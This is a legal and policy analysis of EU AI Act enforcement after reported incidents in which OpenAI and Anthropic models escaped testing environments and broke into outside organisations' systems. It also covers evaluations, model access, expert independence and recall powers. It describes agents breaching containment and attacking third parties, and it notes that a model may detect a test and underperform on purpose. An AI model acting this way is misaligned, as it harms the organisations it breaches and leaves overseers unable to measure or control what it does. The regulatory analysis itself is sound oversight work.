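| Recipients | About 10 leading developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Subject | Security, external evaluation and monitoring after release | Escapes from testing and what the companies changed afterwards |
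| Replies | All received by 9 November | Reportedly received on 24 November |

The clearest source is Virkkunen, who spoke to four Portuguese journalists in Lisbon on 9 November. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, in Diário de Notícias, reports her as saying that the Commission had questioned all the main AI companies in August and was analysing their answers. She added that it had sent OpenAI and Anthropic "specific questions, more questions" on Friday 6 November.

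The October date probably comes from how the news emerged. The Commission had refused to name any recipients of the August letters until Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic in an interview with a network of news agencies. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) presents this disclosure as the new element, and FinanzNachrichten.de carried a similar report by the news agency dpa-AFX on 9 October. Readers could easily have thought the reports were about a new set of letters.

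On 14 October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both companies over the hacks. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the Euronews article, says the AI Office sent its requests after finding the documents the companies provided voluntarily insufficient. But when Virkkunen described the requests in Dublin that day, she did not name the companies and listed the same subjects as in August, which were security, external evaluation and monitoring.

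Bloomberg also says the Commission contacted both companies in October. But the questions it describes, about details of the breaches and any effects on organisations in the EU, match those of November. The Office may have asked informally in October and put the questions in writing later. A third formal round is possible but unlikely, since KultureGeek reports two requests to each company and Virkkunen described only two in Lisbon.

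The companies had to answer the letters because they concerned models. The choice between a simple request and a formal decision exists only for questions about AI systems, although Hardwareluxx treats it as unknown which of the two the letters were.

### What the Commission learned from the press

In Lisbon, Virkkunen admitted that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She also confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic had sent incident reports, but said the Office still did not know how many incidents had happened, which of them had affected Europe or which models had caused them.

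Her explanation was that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. The Anthropic cases support this, since the company found them only when it reviewed old test runs. The Code of Practice's reporting deadlines start only when a company becomes aware of an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents could report every one it knew of on time and still leave the Office badly informed.

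Virkkunen did not say which cases the Commission first learned of from the press, so her remark does not show that either company broke its reporting duty. Some may have been near misses, for which the Code sets no deadline, or incidents at companies that have not signed it. In others, the press may have covered the incident before the company's deadline to report it. However, if a company knew about a serious incident and did not report it, it would be in breach, and the Commission could prove this fairly easily from internal messages.

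The Office also can't use individual reports alone to compare companies, because each describes one event. A company that sends 10 reports may be monitoring carefully, while a competitor that sends none may not have looked. To compare them, the Office would need to know how many test runs each had checked and how, which is why Anthropic's figure of 140,000 runs is useful. The Office could ask every leading developer to carry out a similar search and report how many runs it checked and how many escapes it found.

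So far, the Commission has sent its questions about incidents only to OpenAI and Anthropic, although Virkkunen said in Lisbon that other companies had had incidents too. The Commission may have started with the two best-documented cases. But both companies had published accounts of what went wrong, and a company that had said less might conclude that disclosing less leads to fewer questions. Sending the same questions to Google DeepMind and Meta would remove that impression.

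The member states have played little visible part in the case. On 16 November, the AI Office updated the Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, on its enforcement work. Two days later, the AI Board heard a review of technological developments, but Uuk's summary of that meeting does not mention the two companies. The Board may have learned about the requests in another way. No alert from the Panel preceded the requests, so it is unclear whether the Act required the Office to inform the Board.

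### The proceedings reportedly planned

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, though the decision might slip to January. Its sources were unnamed people familiar with the matter. A Commission spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing both companies' answers.

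The two statements are compatible, because officials can prepare a case before the Commission decides on it, and a spokesperson would be unlikely to announce a decision in advance. The second replies had arrived only ten days earlier, according to KultureGeek, so officials had probably formed much of their view from the August answers, the incident reports and what the companies had published. The Commission had not publicly confirmed any plan to open proceedings by then.

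Opening proceedings would mainly signal that officials consider a fine a realistic outcome and want to build a case that would survive in court. It would not mean that the Commission had found a breach. Articles 91 to 93 do not list opening proceedings as a separate step, and the Commission can send more questions or order an evaluation without doing so.

KultureGeek says the Commission wants to know whether the companies adequately assessed the risks from their models' capabilities and took the necessary precautions. Bloomberg's sources describe a possible "failure of risk assessment during internal research". On this theory, the company's mistake was to run a dangerous test without working out what the model might do if the barriers failed. The break-in would be evidence of that mistake, and the Commission would not need to show that the company intended the break-in.

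Bloomberg expects the proceedings to increase tension with the United States because President Trump accuses the EU of using its technology laws against American firms. Virkkunen pointed out in Lisbon that several American states were investigating too. Their investigations weaken the accusation somewhat, but the companies could still contest a European decision.

### The legal dispute over models in testing

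Article 2 of the Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This does not help OpenAI or Anthropic much, because they build their models to sell access to them. Article 2(8) is more useful to them because it exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the provider places it on the market. The definition of a general-purpose model contains a similar exception.

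According to Punto Informatico, some legal experts conclude that the Act applies only to models already on the market, not to those still in testing. In the Italian version that Punto Informatico quotes, a Commission official says the Commission will not apply the rules during the testing phase. But the official says the Act does become applicable if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, and that this happened with Hugging Face.

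This rule is attractive because it leaves laboratories alone until their work affects others, but it is hard to find in the text of the Act. The duties in Chapter V depend on a provider placing a model on the market, which the Act defines as first supplying it for distribution or use in the Union in the course of a commercial activity. OpenAI supplied nothing to Hugging Face when its agents broke in. The official's words about an impact on the market resemble the definition of systemic risk, but that definition determines which risks count, not when a provider's duties begin.

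Under the official's rule, a company also could not break the Act by containing a test badly, because the Act would not apply during the test. The Act would apply only once the model had escaped, so the Commission could object to what the company did afterwards, such as reporting late. It could not easily bring the case that Bloomberg's sources describe, which is about what the company failed to consider beforehand.

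As Hardwareluxx points out, the exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover "testing in real world conditions". Article 3(57) defines this as the temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation, in order to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. OpenAI's test fits that definition poorly because nobody at OpenAI set out to gather data from Hugging Face, even though a test that reaches live systems is a real-world test in everyday language. The Anthropic tests fit slightly better because they had a real internet connection, but that connection was also accidental.

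The rules on systemic risk give the Commission better arguments. Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may come from "the development" of a model, as well as from its release and use. Recital 115 requires them to report any serious incident caused by a model's development. Recital 97 says that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". These passages would make less sense if everything before release were permanently outside the Act.

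Recital 97 also supports the other side, because it says that providers' duties apply once a model is on the market and repeats the exception for research. In any case, recitals explain the articles but cannot override them.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 support a broad reading. They say a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the first phase of training, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data. The lifecycle also includes any later development by the same provider, before or after release. The Code's safety chapter likewise commits signatories to managing systemic risks throughout the lifecycle, explicitly including development before a model is on the market.

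Neither the Commission's guidelines nor the Code of Practice can extend the AI Act. The guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of the Act, which a court may reject, and the Code is voluntary. But OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the Code, which commits them to managing risks during testing, so it would be awkward for them to argue that they had never expected to do so. If they broke that commitment, the AI Office would have good reason to trust them less, but it could fine them only if they had also breached the Act.

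### A model already on the market

Virkkunen's question about which models caused the incidents is legally important because the models may not all have been on the EU market at the time of the tests. Anadolu Agency, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), reports that the breaches involved Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, in tests that went back to April. The internal model was presumably unreleased. For the other two, the Commission would have to compare the date of each breach with the date Anthropic first offered the model in the EU.

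Suppose a company releases a model in the Union in May and tests its hacking abilities again in July. Article 2(8) exempts only activity before the release, so the duties in Article 55 apply to the July test. If the model breaks into another company's systems, the Commission can ask whether the provider had assessed that risk and taken reasonable precautions. It can do so without relying on the official's theory about escape.

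Developers often switch off safeguards for such tests or use a version with extra training, and customers may never have had access to the version tested. Under the guidelines, these versions are still stages in the life of one model, though the provider might argue that it was testing a different one. Counting them as one model seems right when a version differs only in its safeguards, because the underlying network is the same and the test is meant to find out what that network can do.

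It is less obvious for a version with months of additional training and much stronger capabilities. A provider may sell that version under a new name and treat it as a new product in every other way. The Commission could still rely on its guidelines, but a court might think the development exemption would mean very little if a company could never use it for a successor to an existing model.

### A model not yet on the market

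The lawyers' case is strongest for a model that the provider never releases in the Union. Testing it is the kind of activity that Article 2(8) exempts, and no later release brings the model under Chapter V. The model could harm a victim as badly as one on sale, but under the Act, harm alone does not make the duties apply.

The Commission may have a way around this, because its guidelines also count some internal use as placing a model on the market, if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others or affects people's rights in the Union. For example, if an AI company used an unreleased model every day to write the software behind its chatbot, the Commission could argue that the model was already on the market, so a hacking test on it would no longer count as coming before release. But the Commission would have to prove the internal use, and a test on its own would not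 be enough.

The case is harder if the company releases the model a few months after the incident. The Commission could say that the duties begin at release but cover risks from the model's whole development, so the provider must then explain what went wrong in testing and what it changed. This is a sensible reading of Article 55, and a provider that released the model without dealing with a known escape would face serious legal consequences. It is much less clear that the Commission could also fine the provider for the original test. Its lawyers would answer that Article 2(8) exempts the test itself, and that releasing the model later does not make the test unlawful.

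A model can also escape while its provider is still planning to release it. Before the July incidents, Farrell argued that the Act addresses the risks of offensive hacking abilities throughout a model's lifecycle, including pre-training, according to a summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. On this view, the AI Office had a legal basis to seek some oversight of Anthropic's Mythos if the company planned to offer it in the EU.

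Article 52 partly supports Farrell, since a provider may have to notify the Commission of a model well before releasing it, and it would make little sense for the Office to then ignore the model. But a duty to notify does not prove that all four duties in Article 55 already apply. A test based on the company's plans would also be difficult to enforce, because a company can postpone a release in Europe or say that it has not decided.

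Under the current text, the Commission has a strong case when a model has been released, but a weak one when the model never reaches the market. The cases in between remain uncertain until the Court of Justice rules on them. Officials would be wise to base any proceedings on a model that was already on sale in the Union when it escaped.

### Incidents before August 2026

OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and the Anthropic breaches took place before the Commission's powers began on 2 August 2026. The duties in Article 55 had already applied for a year, so the timing does not make the companies' conduct lawful. The Commission can still ask about that conduct, since it needs to know how a company handled past failures to judge whether the company complies now.

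A fine is harder to impose because Article 101 did not yet apply in July, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights prohibits a heavier penalty than the one that applied when the offence was committed. A company could argue that no EU fine existed for its mistake at the time. The Commission would have to answer that the breach continued after 2 August, for example because the company kept running similar tests without repairing its containment or updating its risk assessment. Answers to the questions about what each company changed after the incidents could provide evidence for this.

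Later incidents would avoid the problem. Virkkunen told the journalists in Lisbon that the questions concerned incidents from recent months, and the requests covered all breaches of containment. If one of these breaches happened in September and involved a model already on the EU market, it could make a stronger case than the attack on Hugging Face, even if it did less damage.

### Whether dangerous tests should be exempt

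There are good reasons to exempt testing. A company has to find out whether its model can hack before it can decide which safeguards the model needs, and the Act requires adversarial testing. If every accident led to a fine, some companies might choose easier tests or look less carefully through their records. Anthropic discovered its three cases by searching for them, and the next company will be less inclined to search if the main result for Anthropic is an investigation.

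On the other hand, a hacking test before release can be one of the riskiest stages of a model's development. The developer may have switched off the safeguards, and it does not yet know how capable the model is. If testing before release is completely exempt, the AI Office may have no say over an experiment that could damage a hospital's network, even though it can supervise a chatbot that millions of people use safely. The exemption does not protect the people affected, although Article 2(8) still requires companies to follow other EU law, such as the rules on personal data.

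The Commission could reduce the conflict by being lenient with companies that had strong containment, noticed an escape quickly and reported it, even if the incident was embarrassing, and much stricter with those that ignored obvious weaknesses or kept an escape secret. It could adopt this policy for released models now. For unreleased models, it would be safer for the Parliament and the Council to amend Article 2(8) so that it no longer exempts hacking tests on the most capable models, because a court may well reject the Commission's current interpretation.

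## The next step: evaluating a model

A provider can answer all of the Commission's questions and still leave officials unsure whether its model is dangerous. The provider may have run the wrong tests, or the model may have performed worse in them than it could. Article 92 therefore lets the AI Office test a model itself, and lets the Commission appoint independent experts to do it. By early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any such evaluation, although the detailed rules for one had been in force since August.

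### When the AI Office may test a model

The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for evaluating a general-purpose AI model. The AI Office may evaluate any such model to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model with systemic risk to investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

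In practice, the Commission must ask questions before it can use the compliance ground. The August requests could meet this requirement for the ten or so developers that received the safety questions. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Office sent the requests on 24 August under the title "Simple request for information", which probably explains why the Commission's spokesman called them simple requests. Companies still had to answer them, so a poor answer should count as insufficient information.

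The systemic-risk ground requires neither an earlier request nor an alert, which makes it the better choice in an urgent case. But it covers only models that already count as models with systemic risk. If the Panel warned about a model trained with slightly less than 10^25 operations, the Commission would have to designate the model before the Office could use this ground. Without that designation, the Office would have to rely on the compliance ground and wait for the provider's answers.

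On either ground, the AI Office must consult the AI Board before it evaluates the model. Article 92 does not require a meeting, so the Office could presumably consult the member states in writing within days. Before the Commission requests access, the Office may also hold a structured dialogue with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards. The dialogue can save the testers from repeating work, but it also gives the provider some idea of what they will look for.

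The Office conducts the evaluation, while the Commission appoints the experts, requests access to the model and adopts the detailed rules. Those rules make this division less clear, because their first recital describes Article 92(1) as empowering "the Commission" to conduct evaluations, although the article gives that power to the AI Office.

### Access to the model

The European Commission set out the detailed rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which it adopted on 20 July with the approval of a committee of member states. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, the rules entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the power to evaluate began.

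The Commission requests access by a decision, which must specify the technical means, the parts of the model concerned, the conditions and the deadline. The decision may also set minimum speed and capacity. These matter because a thorough hacking test can take thousands of attempts, and a provider that allowed only a few per hour could make the test useless without refusing access.

Article 92 itself mentions only programming interfaces, "further appropriate technical means and tools" and source code. The Implementing Regulation is much more specific. The table lists the kinds of access it names, with a likely use for each:

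| Kind of access | What testers could do with it |
|---|---|
| Programming interface (API) | Test the model as customers receive it |
| Internal access | Test versions that customers cannot reach, such as one without safeguards |
| Source code | Check how the safeguards and other software around the model work |
| Model weights | Run the model on other computers or train it further |
| Hosting infrastructure | Check how well the provider protects the model against theft |
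| Inspecting and changing the system's state during use | Look for signs that the model recognises a test and behaves differently |

The Commission may ask for as much access as the provider's own employees have, or more, but the access must be appropriate to the purpose of the evaluation. A demand for the weights would be easy to justify in a case about cyber risks but very hard in one about a missing copyright policy. Providers had a chance to object to these powers because, according to the law firm CMS, the Commission's consultation draft already included weights and hosting infrastructure.

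A provider can ask for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. The Commission must then consider whether the delay would harm its investigation.

Deciding where to run the tests is difficult. If the Commission copied the weights to its own computers, thieves would have a second place to steal them from. If it tested the model on the provider's machines, the provider could watch the tests and later train the model to pass them. The Implementing Regulation addresses the second problem by letting the Commission require the provider to switch off any logging that could record the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation.

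Providers also use the logs to detect misuse, so logging needs to stay on when testers check whether a company would notice a customer planning an attack. Logs are also the best way to reconstruct what happened if a model escapes. The Commission could leave logging on for some tests and keep its own records of the rest.

### The independent experts

The Commission can appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly, which is the quickest route. It can also publish a call for experts, keep a standing list of suitable applicants, or buy the work through public procurement.

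All appointed experts must be independent of AI providers. In assessing this, the Commission must consider any ownership, management, staff or resources that the expert shares with others, and any contracts with the provider concerned or another provider over at least the previous 12 months. It must also consider whether the expert has carried out evaluations for the Commission before, presumably because an expert who depends on Commission contracts may be inclined to find what officials expect.

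These are factors to weigh, and none automatically excludes anyone. A strict approach would rule out much of the field, since the firms with the most experience of testing advanced models got it by working for the developers. Christoph describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller than the AI Office's staff. A lenient approach would give the provider an easy argument in court. A sensible middle course would be to refuse anyone with a recent contract with the provider under evaluation, but accept disclosed work for other developers if the expert's income does not depend on it.

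The provider may object to an expert. The Commission may end the appointment if the objections "manifestly and unequivocally" prove that the expert does not meet the criteria. The Implementing Regulation does not suspend the evaluation while the Commission considers the objections.

Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission has to assess their information security before it appoints them. But the Implementing Regulation has no rules on containing the model during a test, even though the Anthropic breaches began with a configuration error at an outside testing company. An official hacking test that broke into a real hospital would be a disaster for the AI Office. The Commission would be wise to write containment requirements into every expert's contract.

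The experts the Commission appoints are separate from the external evaluators that providers hire under the Code of Practice. The AI Office has organised a workshop on the qualifications of the providers' evaluators, and the Commission's invitation expressly excluded the requirements for its own experts. A company may therefore be qualified to evaluate OpenAI's models under the Code but too close to OpenAI to test them for the Commission.

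### What a test of hacking ability would have to establish

The Commission can demand that a provider mitigate a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about that risk. For cyber offence, the evaluators would have to measure what the model can do, how well its safeguards prevent misuse, and how much of the dangerous ability an attacker could still access.

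Suppose the AI Office builds 20 simulated hospital networks and gives each version of a model the same amount of time to break into them. The results might be:

| Version tested | Networks broken into |
|---|---|
| The best model of a year earlier, without safeguards | 1 of 20 |
| The new model, without safeguards | 13 of 20 |
| The new model as customers receive it | 0 of 20 |
| The same, after testers spent a week looking for ways round the safeguards | 11 of 20 |

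The rise from 1 to 13 shows that the new model has a capability its predecessors lacked. The zero shows that the safeguards stop an ordinary customer who simply asks for an attack. But a patient criminal could recover most of the capability within a week, and this result would support a demand for stronger safeguards.

If the testers had broken into no networks after a week, the model would be just as capable, but the Commission would have much weaker grounds to act. It could still ask how well the company protects the weights, since anyone who stole them would have the model without safeguards, which broke into 13 networks. If that version had broken into only one network, weak safeguards would hardly matter for this risk.

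A provider could dispute such results in several ways. It might point out that simulated networks often have no defenders, so a model may do better there than against a hospital whose security staff notice and stop the intrusion. It might also show that criminals can get the same help from a model that anyone can download. That would be a strong objection, because a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, and restricting one company's model would do little good if a free alternative were equally dangerous. The evaluators should therefore test the best freely available models on the same networks.

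Low scores need even more caution. A high score proves that the model can do at least that much, but a low score may understate its abilities, either because the testers gave it poor tools or because it detected the test and deliberately underperformed. Internal access would help, since the testers could look for signs of deliberate underperformance and train the model further on hacking tasks.

The Act sets no threshold for the remaining danger, and in practice the leading companies set their own limits for acceptable risk. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that access to models will not solve this problem. Providers decide what "safe" means, when an evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and no rule requires them to disclose these as their own choices. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating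 them.

A taxonomy would make it easier to compare companies' reports. It would help less in an official evaluation, where the AI Office chooses the tests but still needs a standard for judging the results. A company could respond to the 11 networks in the example by saying that this level of risk is acceptable under its framework. The Office would have a better answer if it had written down, before the tests began, which results it would consider serious. Otherwise, the company could say that officials had chosen the standard to fit the result.

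### Tests that are not evaluations under Article 92

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission could evaluate models and demand mitigation. In October, Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* described an evaluation as a way to escalate if the information from providers proved insufficient. Article 92 does not require the Commission to announce an evaluation, so it could have begun one quietly. It is unlikely to have done so for OpenAI or Anthropic, because a spokesperson said on 4 December that the Commission had only sent requests for information.

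ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had nevertheless been testing the two companies' models since September. A Commission spokesperson confirmed on 10 September that the agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Clubic's *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*. ENISA got access to Astra about a week after its launch. It got access to Mythos five months after Anthropic's first announcement in April, although the company had agreed in principle in June.

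The power to demand access to a model is in Article 92. Article 55 sets out providers' duties, so Clubic is wrong to say that it lets regulators examine models directly and to present the tests as one of the first practical uses of Article 55. ENISA's access appears to have been voluntary, since Anthropic agreed to it before the Commission could compel anyone. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament had written to Commissioner Henna Virkkunen asking for ENISA to get access. The Commission has not said whether political pressure brought about the agreement.

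ENISA also differs in its main interest, which is how such models can help defenders find and repair weaknesses, and what attackers might do with them. The agency is developing a testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, and the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expressly says the platform is not for checking whether models comply with the AI Act. Still, if ENISA found that it could easily bypass a model's safeguards, the AI Office would have a good reason to open its own evaluation.

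The months before August show why a legal right of access is useful. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had led to no agreement on Mythos, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. Regnier would not say whether the Commission had asked for access. Britain's AI Security Institute was the only European authority that had tested Mythos, and it has no legal power to demand access. Companies give it access partly because its testers are skilled enough to tell them something new, and regulation cannot give the Commission a reputation for that skill.

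### Whether the AI Office has the people

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in late July, days before its powers began. Virkkunen's figure of more than 40 people in the AI safety unit may refer to the same team at another date or include more posts. According to Agence Europe, she said in the same answer to the Parliament that most of them had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

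About ten developers received the safety questions in August, and the Code of Practice names four systemic risks, which makes about 40 combinations of developer and risk. With 36 people, the unit would have less than one person for each combination, even if nobody read model reports or followed up incidents. It would also have to repeat much of the work whenever a developer replaced its best model.

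According to Christoph, Pour Demain found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead. It recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for all supervision of general-purpose models, including copyright and documentation, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 36. But 160 is more than the roughly 140 people who work in the whole Office, so the Office would have to hire. It has to compete for the few specialists with companies that can pay far more than an EU salary.

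Outside contractors can fill part of the gap. In 2025, the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical assistance on AI safety, with separate contracts for the main systemic risks, including cyber offence. That is a modest amount for several years of work on several risks. Contractors can build simulated networks and run the tests, but officials still have to choose what to test, understand the results and defend them against a company that knows its model better than anyone.

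The Office could probably carry out one well-prepared evaluation now, particularly on cyber offence, where its staff have the most relevant experience and it can draw on the Panel and ENISA. It could not regularly check every leading model for every major risk. This weakens deterrence, because a company has less reason to fear an evaluation if it expects one every few years rather than after each release.

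### The member states' calls for independent testing

Several governments asked for more capacity in the autumn of 2026. Hungary made the most ambitious proposal in an October discussion paper. According to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), it wants a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who would join companies' development and testing work and assess the risks. If necessary, the team would slow or stop development of a dangerous model. Hungary's technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, noted that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for outside experts in development and testing, but said companies' voluntary promises were not enough.

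Article 92 already provides a small part of this. During an evaluation, the Commission's experts can have the same access as a company's employees, possibly for weeks. But the evaluation must serve one of the two legal purposes, and the experts leave when it ends. They also have no authority to stop a training run. The Hungarian team would be most useful before a model's release, when the Commission's powers are weakest.

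In a letter sent in November, before a meeting of EU leaders in Dublin, Finland and Estonia wrote that Europe needs an independent capacity to assess the most advanced models and their risks, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*, which relays a Politico report. The leaders agreed only to return to AI on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. At the same meeting, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen spoke of mobilising around €30 billion for large AI computing centres, a tiny fraction of which would fund a first-rate testing team for many years.

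Germany's National Security Council has approved an AI Security Institute modelled on the British one, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*. The institute will have no power to enforce Chapter V, but its specialists could help the AI Office by advising Germany's representative on the AI Board or by serving as appointed experts. However, if other large countries create similar institutes, they may compete with the Office for staff and ask the same companies for access to the same models.

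### The Commission's answer

Virkkunen said in October that the EU has sufficient tools to deal with AI systems that escape control, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). She pointed to the Scientific Panel's 60 experts and the guidance companies had received on evaluating their models. She has a good case on access, since few authorities anywhere can demand a company's model weights. But the member states complained mainly about the capacity to use such powers. Panel members have other jobs, and guidance to companies does not give the Office its own testers.

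The Commission has also taken some steps to build evaluation capacity. It says Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, will support the Office's model testing and evaluation. Its larger plan is a call for an EU evaluation capacity that must cover cybersecurity and that it expects to be operational in 2027. The Action Plan says this is urgent because most leading organisations that test models before release work outside the EU. The new body would test models' capabilities and the effectiveness of their safeguards, the two measurements the AI Office would need in a case about cyber offence.

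The European Commission wants the new body to help providers comply with the Act and the Code and also to support the AI Office's regulatory work, but these roles could conflict. If OpenAI hired the body to evaluate a model before release, the Commission would have to take that recent contract into account before appointing it to test OpenAI's models. The body might also be reluctant to find a serious danger in a model it had recently judged acceptable.

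The Commission could avoid most of this by giving the body public funding and separate teams for the two kinds of work. It could also bar the body from testing a model for the Commission if the body had already tested it for the provider. Keeping the work separate would be harder in a small organisation, where a few hacking specialists might be the only people able to do either job.

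## Later steps: demanding mitigation and restricting a model

Once the Commission has found that a model is dangerous or that its provider is breaking the rules, it can demand changes under Article 93. According to the European Commission's page on the article, it may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- **Point (a):** the provider takes appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54.
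- **Point (b):** the provider mitigates a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it.
- **Point (c):** the provider restricts the supply of the model, withdraws it or recalls it.

By early December 2026 the Commission had not publicly made any such demand, so there is no case yet to show how it interprets these points.

### What restriction, withdrawal and recall mean

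A restriction limits who may use a model or what they may use it for. The Decoder reports that Anthropic voluntarily restricted Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026, giving access only to selected technology partners and cybersecurity companies. In a withdrawal, the provider stops supplying the model to new customers. In a recall, the provider also gets the model back from existing customers or disables it.

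The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, although Article 93 uses both words for models. The definitions still work reasonably well for a model that a bank runs on its own computers. A withdrawal would stop the provider from selling the model to a second bank, and a recall would require the provider to have the first bank's copy deleted or disabled. If customers use a model over the internet, they have no copy, and the provider can both withdraw and recall the model by switching it off.

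Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could take these steps "in extreme cases and where necessary". According to Cornelißen, this was the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with actual incidents.

### The missing Article 55

Point (a) covers Article 53, which sets out the duties of all providers, and Article 54, on authorised representatives. It does not cover Article 55, which contains the four extra duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can therefore use point (a) to make a company publish a missing summary of its training data, but not to make it test a model more thoroughly, protect the weights better or report incidents on time.

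The lawmakers may have thought that point (b) covered systemic risks, or they may have made a mistake. Under the recital on enforcement, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, compliance with "the obligations" should be enforceable through such requests, with no exception for Article 55. This suggests that nobody intended a gap, but a recital cannot add a missing article to the list. The Omnibus of July 2026 did not correct the list.

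The Commission can work around much of this problem. Article 53 requires technical documentation that describes how the provider evaluated a model with systemic risk, so the Commission can demand a proper description under point (a). It cannot demand better tests this way. If an incident report is missing, it can ask for the facts under Article 91. It can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55, and most companies would probably rather fix a problem than risk a fine.

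The gap matters most for bad conduct that no test of a model would reveal. If a company regularly reported incidents late, an evaluation of its model might find nothing wrong. The Commission could fine the company for the late reports but could not use point (a) to order it to report faster.

The gap could also affect the cases against OpenAI and Anthropic. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who describe a possible failure of risk assessment, a duty under Article 55. Without an evaluation, the Commission cannot use point (b) either. It could fine the companies, negotiate commitments or go straight to point (c), but it could not order them to assess the risks of their hacking tests properly, which may be the most useful remedy. Adding Article 55 to point (a) would allow such an order.

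### Whether a restriction requires an evaluation

Unlike point (b), point (c) does not require an earlier evaluation. Read literally, Article 93 therefore lets the Commission order a company to withdraw a model that nobody outside the company has tested. The Commission would not need to suspect a systemic risk either, because point (c) applies to every general-purpose model.

It seems odd that the harshest measure has the easiest condition to meet. A provider could argue that the lawmakers cannot have meant this, and cite the same recital, which mentions mitigation "in the case of identified systemic risks as well as" restriction, withdrawal and recall. This wording could mean that the Commission must identify a systemic risk before taking any of these measures.

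The literal reading is probably right, because the lawmakers wrote the condition into one point and left it out of the next. It also makes practical sense. If a withdrawal required an evaluation, a provider could keep its model on the market by refusing to let anyone evaluate it. The provider would risk a fine, but might accept that if the model were very profitable.

The words "necessary and appropriate" still limit what the Commission can do. They reflect the EU principle of proportionality, which the Court of Justice explained in *Fedesa* (1990), a case about hormones in livestock. An authority that can choose between several appropriate measures must take the least onerous one, and its disadvantages must not be out of proportion to the aim. If a provider has not published its training-data summary, a demand under point (a) would almost always be enough, so withdrawal would be unlawful.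 If a model writes working attacks on hospital networks, the Commission would have to explain why blocking such requests or allowing them only for vetted customers would not be enough.

The Commission could sometimes show this without an evaluation. A company might admit in its model report that the safeguards had failed, or several hospitals might report attacks by the same model. But in most cases the Commission would be unwise to go to court without its own test results.

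### Structured dialogue and commitments

During a structured dialogue with the AI Office, the provider of a model with systemic risk may offer to mitigate the risk. The Commission may then make the offer binding and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". The offer must address a systemic risk at Union level, so a provider could not end a copyright case this way.

Christoph points out that this closely resembles the commitments procedure in EU competition law, in which a company offers to change its behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. But the competition rules include safeguards that Article 93 lacks. They require the Commission to first explain its concerns to the company in a preliminary assessment, and to publish a summary of the offer and give outsiders at least a month to comment. Under Article 93, researchers or competitors may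 have no chance to warn that a promise is too weak.

The main argument for commitments is speed. A court case over a fine can take years, and by then the provider will have replaced the model several times. The provider's engineers also know better than officials which changes would work. Christoph thinks commitments could become a powerful tool if the Commission uses them early and openly.

A company can also promise more than the Commission could order. In *Commission v Alrosa* (2010), a competition case about rough diamonds, the Court of Justice held that companies offering commitments knowingly accept that their commitments may go beyond what the Commission could impose. If the same applies under the AI Act, commitments could largely make up for the omission of Article 55. For example, OpenAI could bind itself to assess the risks of every hacking test in advance.

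Christoph warns that if the talks produce only vague assurances, providers will conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. A Commission decision can make a promise binding, but this helps little if the promise is only to "strengthen containment", because it would be hard to show that the provider had broken it. The AI Office could much more easily check a promise to run hacking tests only on machines without an internet connection, to have an outside engineer inspect those machines before each test, and to send the Office the inspection results for three years.

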